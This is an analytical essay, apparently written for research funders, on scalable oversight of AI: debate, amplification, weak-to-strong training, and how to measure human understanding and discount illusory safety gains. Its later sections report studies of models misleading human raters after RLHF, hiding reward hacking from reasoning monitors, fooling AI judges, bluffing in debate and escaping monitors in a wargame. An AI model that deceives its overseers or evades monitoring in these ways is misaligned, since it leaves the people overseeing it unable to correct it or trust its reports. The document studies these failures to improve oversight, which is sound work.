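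Another commenter on the same post has a good reply to this. If people keep building larger models whose work they can't judge, they will train those models on whatever they can measure in the outside world, such as sales or clicks. That would produce increasingly smart systems that "can predict and manipulate observable features of the world". Compared with training on such measurements, a more accurate signal makes AI safer even if the overseer learns nothing. This is a reason to prefer amplified human judgement to crude measurements, but it doesn't supply step 2.

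### One rise in accuracy, two overseers

Suppose the company tests its overseer on 100 past nights, half of them with a break-in. She gets 70 right on her own and 90 with an AI tool. The tool has two versions, which give the same verdict for every night. The first names the decisive lines and explains them, and she checks the explanation before she agrees. The second only answers "yes" or "no", and she copies the answer.

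The labels are identical, so a model trained on them will turn out the same either way. A paper about either version could report the same 20-point gain.

Suppose that all ten remaining mistakes are break-ins through the maintenance staff's account, which both versions treat as harmless. The overseer with the first version keeps reading that a change was fine because the maintenance account made it, and she may eventually ask who has the password. The overseer with the second version has no way to notice the pattern. The second version adds ability but no understanding, so if protection means understanding, its net effect is negative for any positive c.

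That verdict is a little harsh, because the second version does catch break-ins that she would have missed. People can rely on smoke alarms without knowing how they work because somebody has tested them with real smoke. The tool needs a similar test that doesn't depend on the tool itself. Burns and colleagues hope that weak-to-strong training could one day produce safety classifiers (models that flag dangerous behaviour) that are better than their human teachers. Such a classifier would resemble the second version, and its value would depend on evidence that it had learned what is dangerous rather than what its teachers believed was dangerous.

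An explanation doesn't always produce understanding either. In the Future of Life Institute's *Iterated Amplification and Debate*, expert debaters argue about a quantum algorithm in front of a lay judge. One claims that the other's definition contradicts the first line of a Wikipedia article. The judge could rule on that claim without learning how the algorithm works, and could be wrong about whether there is a contradiction. At best, the judge learns that one debater made an error.

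In iterated amplification, an overseer who combines the answers to ten subquestions can explain what her verdict rests on. That understanding can be lost once the model has learned to give the verdict directly, because nobody has to look at the ten answers again. Developers want this training step because the amplified system is slow and expensive to run, and CeSIA adds that the system can become too complex for people to follow anyway. A team that cared about the safety story could keep running the amplified system on a sample of questions and investigate whenever its verdict differed from the trained model's. These checks would cost extra and wouldn't improve the product.

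### A proof that nobody could explain

The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates how a reliable signal can confirm a result well before people understand it. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a formula whose zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. It states that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The accompanying four-page note did not contain the proof. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument.

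Checking a major proof usually takes mathematicians months, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. This time it took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the result on four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
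- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
- Several separate checking programs accepted the proof.

Yet *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Lean checks proofs without relying on anyone's fallible judgement, so it is not a case of weak-signal amplification. It is closer to what amplification would deliver if it worked perfectly and the overseer learned nothing. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicts that the same methods will make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. If he is right, oversight research that makes more tasks testable also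 adds to the tasks AI will soon be very good at.

Human understanding of the proof has since improved a fair amount, but unevenly. Readers began to map the argument on the day of the release, and *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lays it out in three steps. First, arithmetic sets an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. Second, a zero to the right of the line would push such a sum past the limit, so there can be none there. Third, the zeta function is symmetrical about the line, so there can be none to the left either. Mathematicians understand the second and third steps well but have difficulty with the first.

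Two days after the release, Rubinstein offered *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page working guide written with the help of several AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from the limit on the sums, but reduces that limit to thirteen further statements that it doesn't prove. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof about 230 times shorter than the original, along with a longer edition meant for reading. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) follows that longer edition and presents the argument in ordinary mathematical prose, for a broader form of the hypothesis.

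Readers still need time to absorb a proof after its full text is released. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for Jack Thorne's talk on the proof, as Plus Maths reports in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The next day, twelve days after the full proof was released, Holtz (2026) published a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* that still takes the hardest part, an arithmetic bound, as given.

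Some philosophers think this should bother mathematicians a great deal. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, point out that in principle anyone can check a traditional proof without trusting anyone else, because people can grasp its ideas. "Empty" seems too strong for a proof that people began explaining within days, often with AI's help. But their distinction between seeing a reason and accepting a verdict separates the two versions of the company's tool.

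The lack of understanding did little harm here, for reasons that rarely apply to other work. People knew exactly what the code was supposed to prove, so they didn't have to read its 17 million lines. The proof also couldn't do anything, and the checkers worked on an inert copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files. By contrast, no short statement captures everything a computer network's owners want from a plan to defend it, and the parts of the plan that nobody reads may be dangerous.

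### When neither side can find the flaw

Debate is supposed to do better than a bare verdict because the losing side has to concede a particular point. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a way this can fail, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains a mistake, and neither debater knows where it is.

For example, Alice claims that an enormous number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob runs a quick test and learns that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them may take more computing power than he has. He knows that at least one of the 100 claims is false but can't say which. If only one is false, a judge who examines ten of them at random will miss it 90% of the time.

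In this example Bob could try to explain the quick test to the judge, but in messier disputes he may have no such test. Then he can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater could say about any long argument, even a correct one. So the judge will reject good arguments if she listens to such complaints and accept bad ones if she ignores them.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as an answer. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims, as before, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then has to pick a probability to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim in the same way until the question is small enough for a person to settle.

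Bob no longer has to find the mistake, because he can give each of the 100 ranges a 99% chance of containing no factor. Disputing a figure is roughly like betting against it at fair odds. If Alice bets that a range is less likely to contain a factor than Bob says, she wins 1 cent 99 times in 100 and loses 99 cents the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She can't expect to beat him because she doesn't know which range contains a factor.

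Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent has. The most important assumption is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. A chain of 100 independent steps that must all be right is very unstable, because even if each step is 99% likely to be right, the whole chain has only a 37% chance. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that still holds when there is some doubt about its parts, and some true claims may not have one.

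The method is an advance on the obfuscation problem, but it helps the capability story more than the safety story. When Bob wins, the judge correctly refuses to believe that the number is prime, which gives a good training signal, but nobody learns which range contains the factor. Similarly, if the argument were about the safety of a power station, the judge would be right to reject the plan but wouldn't know what was wrong with it or whether someone had put the flaw there on purpose.

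### Who checks the assistant

Every procedure that helps the overseer assumes that the help is good. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* describes this as a worse problem than the advance in capabilities. People argue that a system is safe because they judged it with a safe assistant, but nobody has shown how to build the safe assistant. This argument is an induction without a base case. Even if each safe system reliably produced a safe successor, somebody would still have to show that the first one was safe.

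Lean's chain of trust does have something like a base case. It ends in fairly small checking programs, and two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. An assistant that summarises code or criticises a business plan has no such guarantee.

Amplification offers a partial answer. The first model in the log example learned only to judge single lines, from a person who needed no help, and a model that weak is probably harmless and fairly easy to test. The induction step still has to hold, and CeSIA lists two conditions for it: neither combining copies of a model nor training a new model to imitate the combination may introduce bad behaviour. Small failures of either kind can accumulate over the rounds. If each round had a 98% chance of preserving good behaviour, ten rounds would have an 82% chance. Debate offers a different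 answer, because the debaters needn't be honest as long as each gains by exposing the other. But two copies of the same model may share a blind spot, or both may gain by confusing the judge.

The post also suggests having a human overseer judge a system twice, once with AI help and once without, and deploying it only if she finds it safe both times. A bad assistant could then never get approval for something the overseer would have rejected on her own. But she also can't approve anything too complicated for her to judge unaided. This use of oversight research therefore adds safety checks without opening up new tasks, so it fits the capability story least of all the uses described here.

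### Oversight as a way to buy cheaper labels

Some safety researchers think all this puts too much weight on work that people could never understand. In their view, the first dangerous systems may not be much smarter than people. Given enough time, a person could understand almost any one of such a system's actions, but there would be far too many to check them all. On this view, the purpose of scalable oversight is to get good judgements for less money.

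Suppose a company's AI systems make 10,000 changes to its software each week, and a person needs two days to review one change thoroughly. Reviewing every change would take 4,000 people. If an AI tool let a person do a review of the same quality in 20 minutes, about 83 people could review them all.

This view makes the gap between the two stories look smaller, because the overseer can always choose a label and request the full explanation. The company could give 100 changes a week the two-day review. If 2% of changes contained a particular flaw, the reviewers would have an 87% chance of finding it at least once in a week. But if the AI did something terrible in only one change out of 10,000, the chance of picking that change would be 1%. Audits are therefore good at catching bad habits, but they would usually miss a system that misbehaves only when it has a rare opportunity.

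Product teams also want cheaper labels. If the tool saves reviewers' time, a company can use some of that time for audits, or it can collect many more labels and train a better product. A funder who takes this view should therefore ask about the developer's plans as well as the tool.

### Questions for the funder to ask

Most proposals will contain some of each story, and the label "oversight" won't settle how much. A few questions help.

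- What does the overseer have in front of her when she approves the work? If it is only a score or a verdict, the project is on the capability story. If it is a reason, she also needs some way to check it without relying on the assistant that supplied it.
- What happens to the reasons after training? In amplification they can disappear as soon as the model learns to answer directly, unless somebody plans to keep looking at them.
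- Who has tested the assistant, apart from another assistant?
- Will the developer spend any of the time it saves on finding out what its systems are doing?
- Would the team call the project a success if accuracy stayed flat but the overseers caught problems they used to miss? A team on the safety story should say yes without much hesitation.

The funder can also read the proposal's list of experiments. If the experiments test only the model and not the people who supervise it, the team is relying on the capability story, whatever they wrote in the introduction.

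## Measuring whether human understanding keeps pace

A team can test its overseers as well as its model and still not measure what the overseers understand. With an AI tool, the security worker labeled 90 nights in 100 correctly instead of 70, but that doesn't show that she knew more. To find out, the company would have to give her a new log without the tool, or ask her how the last intruder got in. Researchers have rarely tested people's knowledge rather than the accuracy of their labels, so most published results are weaker evidence about the understanding gap than they seem.

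### Overseeing from further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to plot the success of oversight against the size of the gap. They borrowed Elo ratings from chess:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Here D is the opponent's lead in points. The overseer wins half the time if D is 0 and about 9% of the time if D is 400.

They had language models play four games in which one model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it.

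- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In debate, a judge chooses between two models that argue for opposite answers.
- In backdoor code, a model hides a fault in a program and a reviewer has to flag it.
- In a wargame, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months. A monitor tries to prevent this, and a third model decides what happens.

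Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The team measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They fitted lines relating general ability to skill at each game, then estimated how well an overseer would do against a system rated 400 points higher in general ability. The estimates allow the overseer to work through models of intermediate strength, each checking the next stronger one, wherever that helps.

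The estimated success rate was 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoor code, 9.4% for the wargame and 51.7% for debate. The debate figure is only slightly better than chance, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so a 10% success rate does reflect some skill, but a monitor that fails nine times in ten provides little oversight.

The slopes are more encouraging, at least for debate. On one set of questions, judges improved as their general ability rose, while stronger debaters were no better at beating them. With backdoored code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer. But stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice.

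No people took part, and the models misbehaved only because the researchers told them to. The curves therefore show weaker AI falling behind stronger AI. The contribution to measuring human understanding is the method of deliberately varying the capability gap between overseer and model to see how quickly oversight fails.

### People with help, compared with experts

Studies with human overseers usually use a design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than the participants but less than experts, then compare the scores of participants working alone, participants with AI help, and experts. If participants with AI help score close to the experts, the oversight method has made up for what the participants didn't know.

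Cotra proposed the design in her 2021 essay, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early version of it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered difficult questions with the simplest kind of help, a chat with an unreliable assistant. Encouragingly, they did substantially better than they had alone, and also better than the assistant alone, so they can't simply have been copying it.

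*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested help from AIs that were trying to win an argument, unlike the assistant in the previous experiment, which made mistakes but wasn't adversarial. The study had 507 participants and covered ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about, with ten questions on each. About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers, in three turns each of at most 100 words. For comparison, some participants instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which could be wrong.

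| What participants did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate, then answered the same question again | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups, with confident votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rises in the top and bottom rows are statistically significant. But the top row starts below 50%, so guessing at random would also have raised it by nearly nine points, more than half of the 16-point rise. The better evidence for debate is that its readers ended up above 50%, while people with a single adviser did not.

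These judgements make poor labels, though filtering them by confidence can help. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgements of people who were at least 85% confident after the debate, accuracy rose to 75%, but only 28% of the judgements remained. Discarding the rest could work for a developer who needs training labels, but not for one who needs to know whether a particular plan is safe.

The row about related questions matters most for understanding. A participant might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then answer a question about an accident in 2000. The debate didn't contain the answer, so a participant could do better only by having learned something about the topic. The team takes the similar final scores, 57.6% and 58.4%, as a sign that the benefit carries over to new questions. That may well be right, but the 95% confidence interval for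 the related questions runs from 49% to 67%, which includes no benefit. The design suits the question, but the study needs many more participants.

Many labs would prefer to run such experiments with AI judges, which are cheaper. Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges, and the results were quite different. Without any planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, worse than guessing. A lab that tested an oversight method only on AI judges could easily be wrong about how the method affects people's judgments.

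Sandwiching is also limited because it needs someone who knows more than the model, or at least an established answer. This limit will matter more each year. Carro and colleagues had no expert group and used the known answers instead. Once a model is ahead of the experts on a task, researchers can still compare people with and without help, but only if they have another way to learn who was right.

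### Whether the judge checks or just listens

Earlier debate experiments had conflicting results, partly because they differed in what the judge could see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about a story that only the debaters could read. AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, by picking the most convincing of several candidate arguments, the judges became more accurate, as the inventors of debate had hoped. But the debaters could quote the hidden story, and the judges may have gained more from that evidence than from the arguments. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind, 2024) also tested tasks with nothing hidden from the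 judge, where the gains were smaller and less consistent.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the reason. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the answer was right. The researchers scored judges separately on right and wrong answers and averaged the two, so that a judge who approved everything would do badly. Adding the critic improved the score by 7 to 16 points, compared with hearing only the proposer, in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models and made no detectable difference in the other two.

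In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said. The rate at which those judges checked the answer for themselves fell by tens of percentage points once a critic was added.

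Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. But the rate of checking is worth measuring, and it would be easy to record for human overseers. For example, when a critic objects to line 40 of a program, a study could record whether the reviewer opens the file. Two reviewers can give the same verdict when only one of them has looked. The one who looked may still have misunderstood what she saw, so the rate is evidence of effort more than of understanding. Still, it measures the reviewer's own behavior, and if it fell while accuracy rose, that would be an early sign that people were deferring to the tool.

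The gains came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong answers. In the successful pairings, they approved wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected good answers about as often as before. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so nearly all of the improvement came from one independent critique. Leaving rebuttals out makes the method less work to run, but the result also means that these judges gained little from following an argument back and forth.

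### Performance gap recovered

Weak-to-strong training has its own standard measure, and proposals often quote it. Performance gap recovered compares a strong model that learned from a weak supervisor with the best that model could have done:

gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose a small model gets 60% of questions right. A large model trained on the small model's labels gets 72%, and the same large model trained on correct labels gets 80%. Training on the small model's labels recovered 12 of the 20 points between 60% and 80%, for a score of 60%. A score of 0% means the large model did no better than the small one, and 100% means it did as well as it does with correct labels.

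When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as able as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on standard language tasks. Adding a reward for confidence raised this to nearly 80%. Others have since used small supervisors in practice, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) refers to many cases in which feedback from small, specialised checking models improved a strong one.

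The measure depends heavily on what goes into it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether it was right. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised the solution first. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.63% with the judge alone and 74.74% with debate. Training on the correct answers gave 77.30%. The team reports that debate recovered 45% of the gap:

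(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

The 45% figure uses the model trained with the judge alone as its floor, whereas the usual formula uses the weak supervisor. The judge could solve 66.70% of the problems itself. If that is the floor, debate recovered 76% of the gap and training with the judge alone recovered 56%. Either floor is acceptable, but a funder can't directly compare the 45% with Burns and colleagues' 80% because the floors differ. The gap is also small, so recovering 45% of it amounts to about two more correct answers in every hundred. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the finding that accuracy stayed near its peak under debate and declined without it. This matters a great deal in practice because developers working on tasks with no known answers can't tell when to stop training.

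Performance gap recovered measures label quality and has no term for human understanding, so it can reach 100% while everyone involved understands the model no better than before. Transcripts from the same experiment show that misleading arguments can still yield useful labels. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations and accusing the other side, in bold type and capitals, of misreading the question. The other side used the same tactics in an extra round of rebuttal, and with that round the weakened judge produced a model nearly as accurate as the standard judge had. The labels were good enough to train on, but a person reading those exchanges to learn about the mathematics would have been misinformed.

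Getting a good score also required limiting the length of the critic's objections. Before the team did this, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge preferred longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless someone restricts them.

### Error rates before and after training

A developer can test people's judgement more directly by comparing how often they misjudge a model's answers before and after it is trained on human approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Participants had a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers to questions about long texts and programming problems were right. After the training, they approved more answers, although the model was no better at the tasks. They also accepted wrong answers more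 often, by about 24 percentage points on the texts and 18 on the programs.

Of the measures so far, this comes closest to showing that the understanding gap is widening. The same kind of people, given the same time, became worse at judging a model whose ability had hardly changed. Its weakness is that busy people with a few minutes are easier to fool than careful reviewers, though such people supply a good deal of the feedback that developers use.

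Later experiments follow the process step by step, with AI judges in place of people. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two very small models to solve grade-school arithmetic problems. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Every few training steps, Wang tested the models on 200 new problems and recorded how many answers were right and how many the judge accepted. The table shows the smaller model's results at the start of training and after 150 steps.

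| Judge | Share the judge accepted | Share actually right |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The judge's approval alone would suggest that training had gone well in all three cases. The wrong answers were fluent. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger model worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the best judge in the table approved the answer.

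The judge does not explain part of the flat accuracy, because the smaller model made no detectable progress even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers. The larger model improved by about five points when rewarded for correct answers, but did not improve with any of the judges.

Wang also asked whether a judge's own skill or the gap between its skill and the model's matters more. Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at spotting wrong answers at the start were less deeply fooled by the end. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge with the bigger lead over its model was fooled sooner, the opposite of what one would expect if the gap were decisive. If the same held for people, teaching overseers more about a subject would protect them even while models pulled further ahead. This hopeful reading rests on thin evidence, because Wang had too few pairings to formally separate the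 two explanations. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the models they judged, whereas the people in the funder's problem will oversee models more able than they are.

Before-and-after tests need a judge that models can't learn to fool, and a better AI judge may not be enough. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict. These models scored highly with a separate "gold-standard" judge by learning to write adversarial answers, which also did well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark that relies on AI judges. Wang could avoid this problem because arithmetic has correct answers. Judging a business plan or a safety case would require someone with much more time than the original overseers had, or a later event that proves one side right.

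### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the writing is a fair account of what the model is doing, a reader can catch problems that don't show in the answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to read the reasoning of another, OpenAI's o3-mini, on programming tasks and look for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs, and it worked even when the moni­toring model was GPT-4o, which is weaker than o3-mini.

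This differs from the measures based on verdicts because it concerns whether an overseer *could* find out what is going on. Reasoning can be readable without anyone reading it, in which case it informs no one. But if the reasoning becomes misleading, even a diligent overseer will learn the wrong thing. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail precisely when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

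In October 2026, Google published figures on what happens when a model's written reasoning can directly affect its reward during training. The figures appear in a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google compared the beginning and end of an existing small training run that was separate from any product.

- Language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the written reasoning.
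- Features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough estimate, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some period at the start and, taking the solution features as a fair guide to the total, 126 in a similar period at the end. Silent shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. That is a much smaller drop than the 61% fall in suspicious words, presumably because the model also used fewer words about each shortcut. An overseer relying on a count of suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had grown.

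Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the training signal. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that run, which is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The case concerns one small run and doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere, but it does show that a training signal can make a model look better while leaving its overseers less able to see what it does. For the funder, this is a gain in capability and a loss in safety, and it would have counted as a success on almost any measure based on approval.

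Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. If a model can easily keep a subject out of its reasoning, the subject's absence proves little. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control, stronger than any current model, and that outsiders didn't know this when it came out because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet. Future models also might not think in words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. Readers can learn less from the text as more of the work happens outside those steps.

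### What a trend test would need

Each of these experiments covers a single point in time. Testing whether understanding keeps pace requires repeating the same measure on successive generations of models. The published results can't simply be compared by date, because the tasks differed. Khan and colleagues hid the story from their judges, Elasky and colleagues hid nothing, and Carro and colleagues made sure that about half their participants started with a false belief. If judges did worse in 2026 than in 2024, these differences could explain the entire decline.

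Suppose a company repeats the same test with three successive models. It asks each model to write 200 changes to some software and hide flaws in some of them. Reviewers with similar training then have an hour per change to find the flaws. Half the reviewers use the funder's oversight tool and half work without it. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

| | Flaws found without the tool | Flaws found with the tool |
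|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 75% |
| Second model | 45% | 68% |
| Third model | 35% | 55% |

The tool helps with every model, by 15, 23 and 20 points, but the scores of reviewers who have it still fall from 75% to 55% across the three models. A funder deciding whether to pay for the tool should compare the scores along each row, and the company deciding whether to train a fourth model should compare those down the right-hand column. Testing only one model would not have revealed the decline, and leaving out the unaided group would have made the tool look useless.

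The flaws have to come from the model under test. If reviewers saw only flaws written by the first model, they would learn its habits and their scores would rise, regardless of what the third model could do. But the company should also mix in some old cases that it has kept secret, as examination boards reuse a few questions from year to year. If scores on the old cases change, the reviewers have changed, and the company can correct for this. Because somebody knows where the hidden flaws are, the test still works when no human expert is better than the model. However, a model that hides flaws on request may behave differently from one that does so without being asked.

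Such a test also has to be large. In the debate experiment with 507 people, the percentages for those who answered the same question twice are consistent with a group of 92. With two groups of that size, researchers could measure a change between generations only to within about 14 percentage points either way. To detect a drop from 60% to 55% reliably, they would need about 1,500 single judgements from each generation. If each reviewer judged 30 cases, that would take only about 50 reviewers per generation, or somewhat more because judgements by the same person are not fully independent.

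Some measures will survive repetition better than others.

| Measure | What a rise shows | Trouble when repeated over generations |
|---|---|---|
| Performance gap recovered | Better labels | The ceiling and floor both move |
| Accuracy with AI help | Better labels from people | Experts and known answers run out |
| Accuracy on related questions, without help | Better-informed people | Needs new questions and many participants |
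| How often overseers check a critic's claims | More effort by people | Habits change as people get used to the tool |
| Share of shortcuts mentioned in written reasoning | More for people to see | Models may stop reasoning in words |

Developers that keep their old models could fill in some earlier results by running new tests on them, as researchers have done with reasoning control and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They can't do the same for human reviewers, because people today have seen far more AI output than reviewers had in 2024. Scores on people therefore have to start from when someone first collects them.

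A single project can't produce such a series, but a funder can ask each team to include one unaided test of its overseers on new cases, using the same cases and instructions as the other teams. This would add a few weeks and some participant fees to a typical proposal, and after two or three rounds of grants the funder would have the beginnings of a trend.

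## Discounting safety gains that are not real or do not last

If a team reports that models trained with its oversight tool score 10 points higher on a safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the funder shouldn't simply count 10 points as the safety gain. Part of the rise may only reflect a more capable model, and a developer may respond to a real gain by building something more dangerous. The funder should also adjust in the project's favour, because developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that improves their products.

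### Safety scores that follow general ability

Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that researchers can raise some safety scores just by building a better model. Hendrycks later co-wrote *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which measures how common this is. The title means presenting capability gains as safety gains. The paper uses three steps to identify benchmarks that make this easy.

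1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread.
2. They combined the twelve scores into one number for each model, the capabilities score:

   capabilities score = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₁₂ × score₁₂

Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the weights (w) that make the capability score differ as much as possible between models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model, got 4.85, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a tiny one, got −7.56. The researchers then tested the same models on each safety benchmark, reversed the scale where a high score meant danger, and correlated the safety ranking with the capability ranking.

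The correlation is 100% if the two rankings match exactly, −100% if one reverses the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. With five models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking lowers the correlation from 100% to 90%. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. They call anything below 40% low.

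| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
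| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts people wrote to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ruthless behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half the benchmarks in the study correlated closely with general capability. The amount of computing used to train a model predicted the scores about as well as general capability did, so a company could improve many of its "safety" results by spending more on training.

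It is hard to guess in advance which benchmarks have this problem. ANLI, an older test built from questions that had fooled earlier models, and tests of jailbreak resistance both use hostile inputs, and people defend them with much the same arguments. But ANLI scores rose with capability (a correlation of 81.5%), while jailbreak resistance did not. Ren and colleagues noticed that tests of moral knowledge seem to follow capability more than tests of behaviour do, but they warned readers not to rely even on this pattern.

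Sometimes a safety measure improves with capabilities because of how it is calculated. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%, and likewise at other confidence levels. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and its stated confidence is always 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Another model is right 90% of the time, but its stated confidence is always 100%. It gets a much better score of 0.10 despite being overconfident. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

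Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also publish its correlation with capability. They want researchers to design benchmarks that separate the two, and developers to stop claiming better safety unless safety has improved relative to capability. They also mention that researchers may be tempted to describe capability work as safety work to win grants, which directly concerns the funder.

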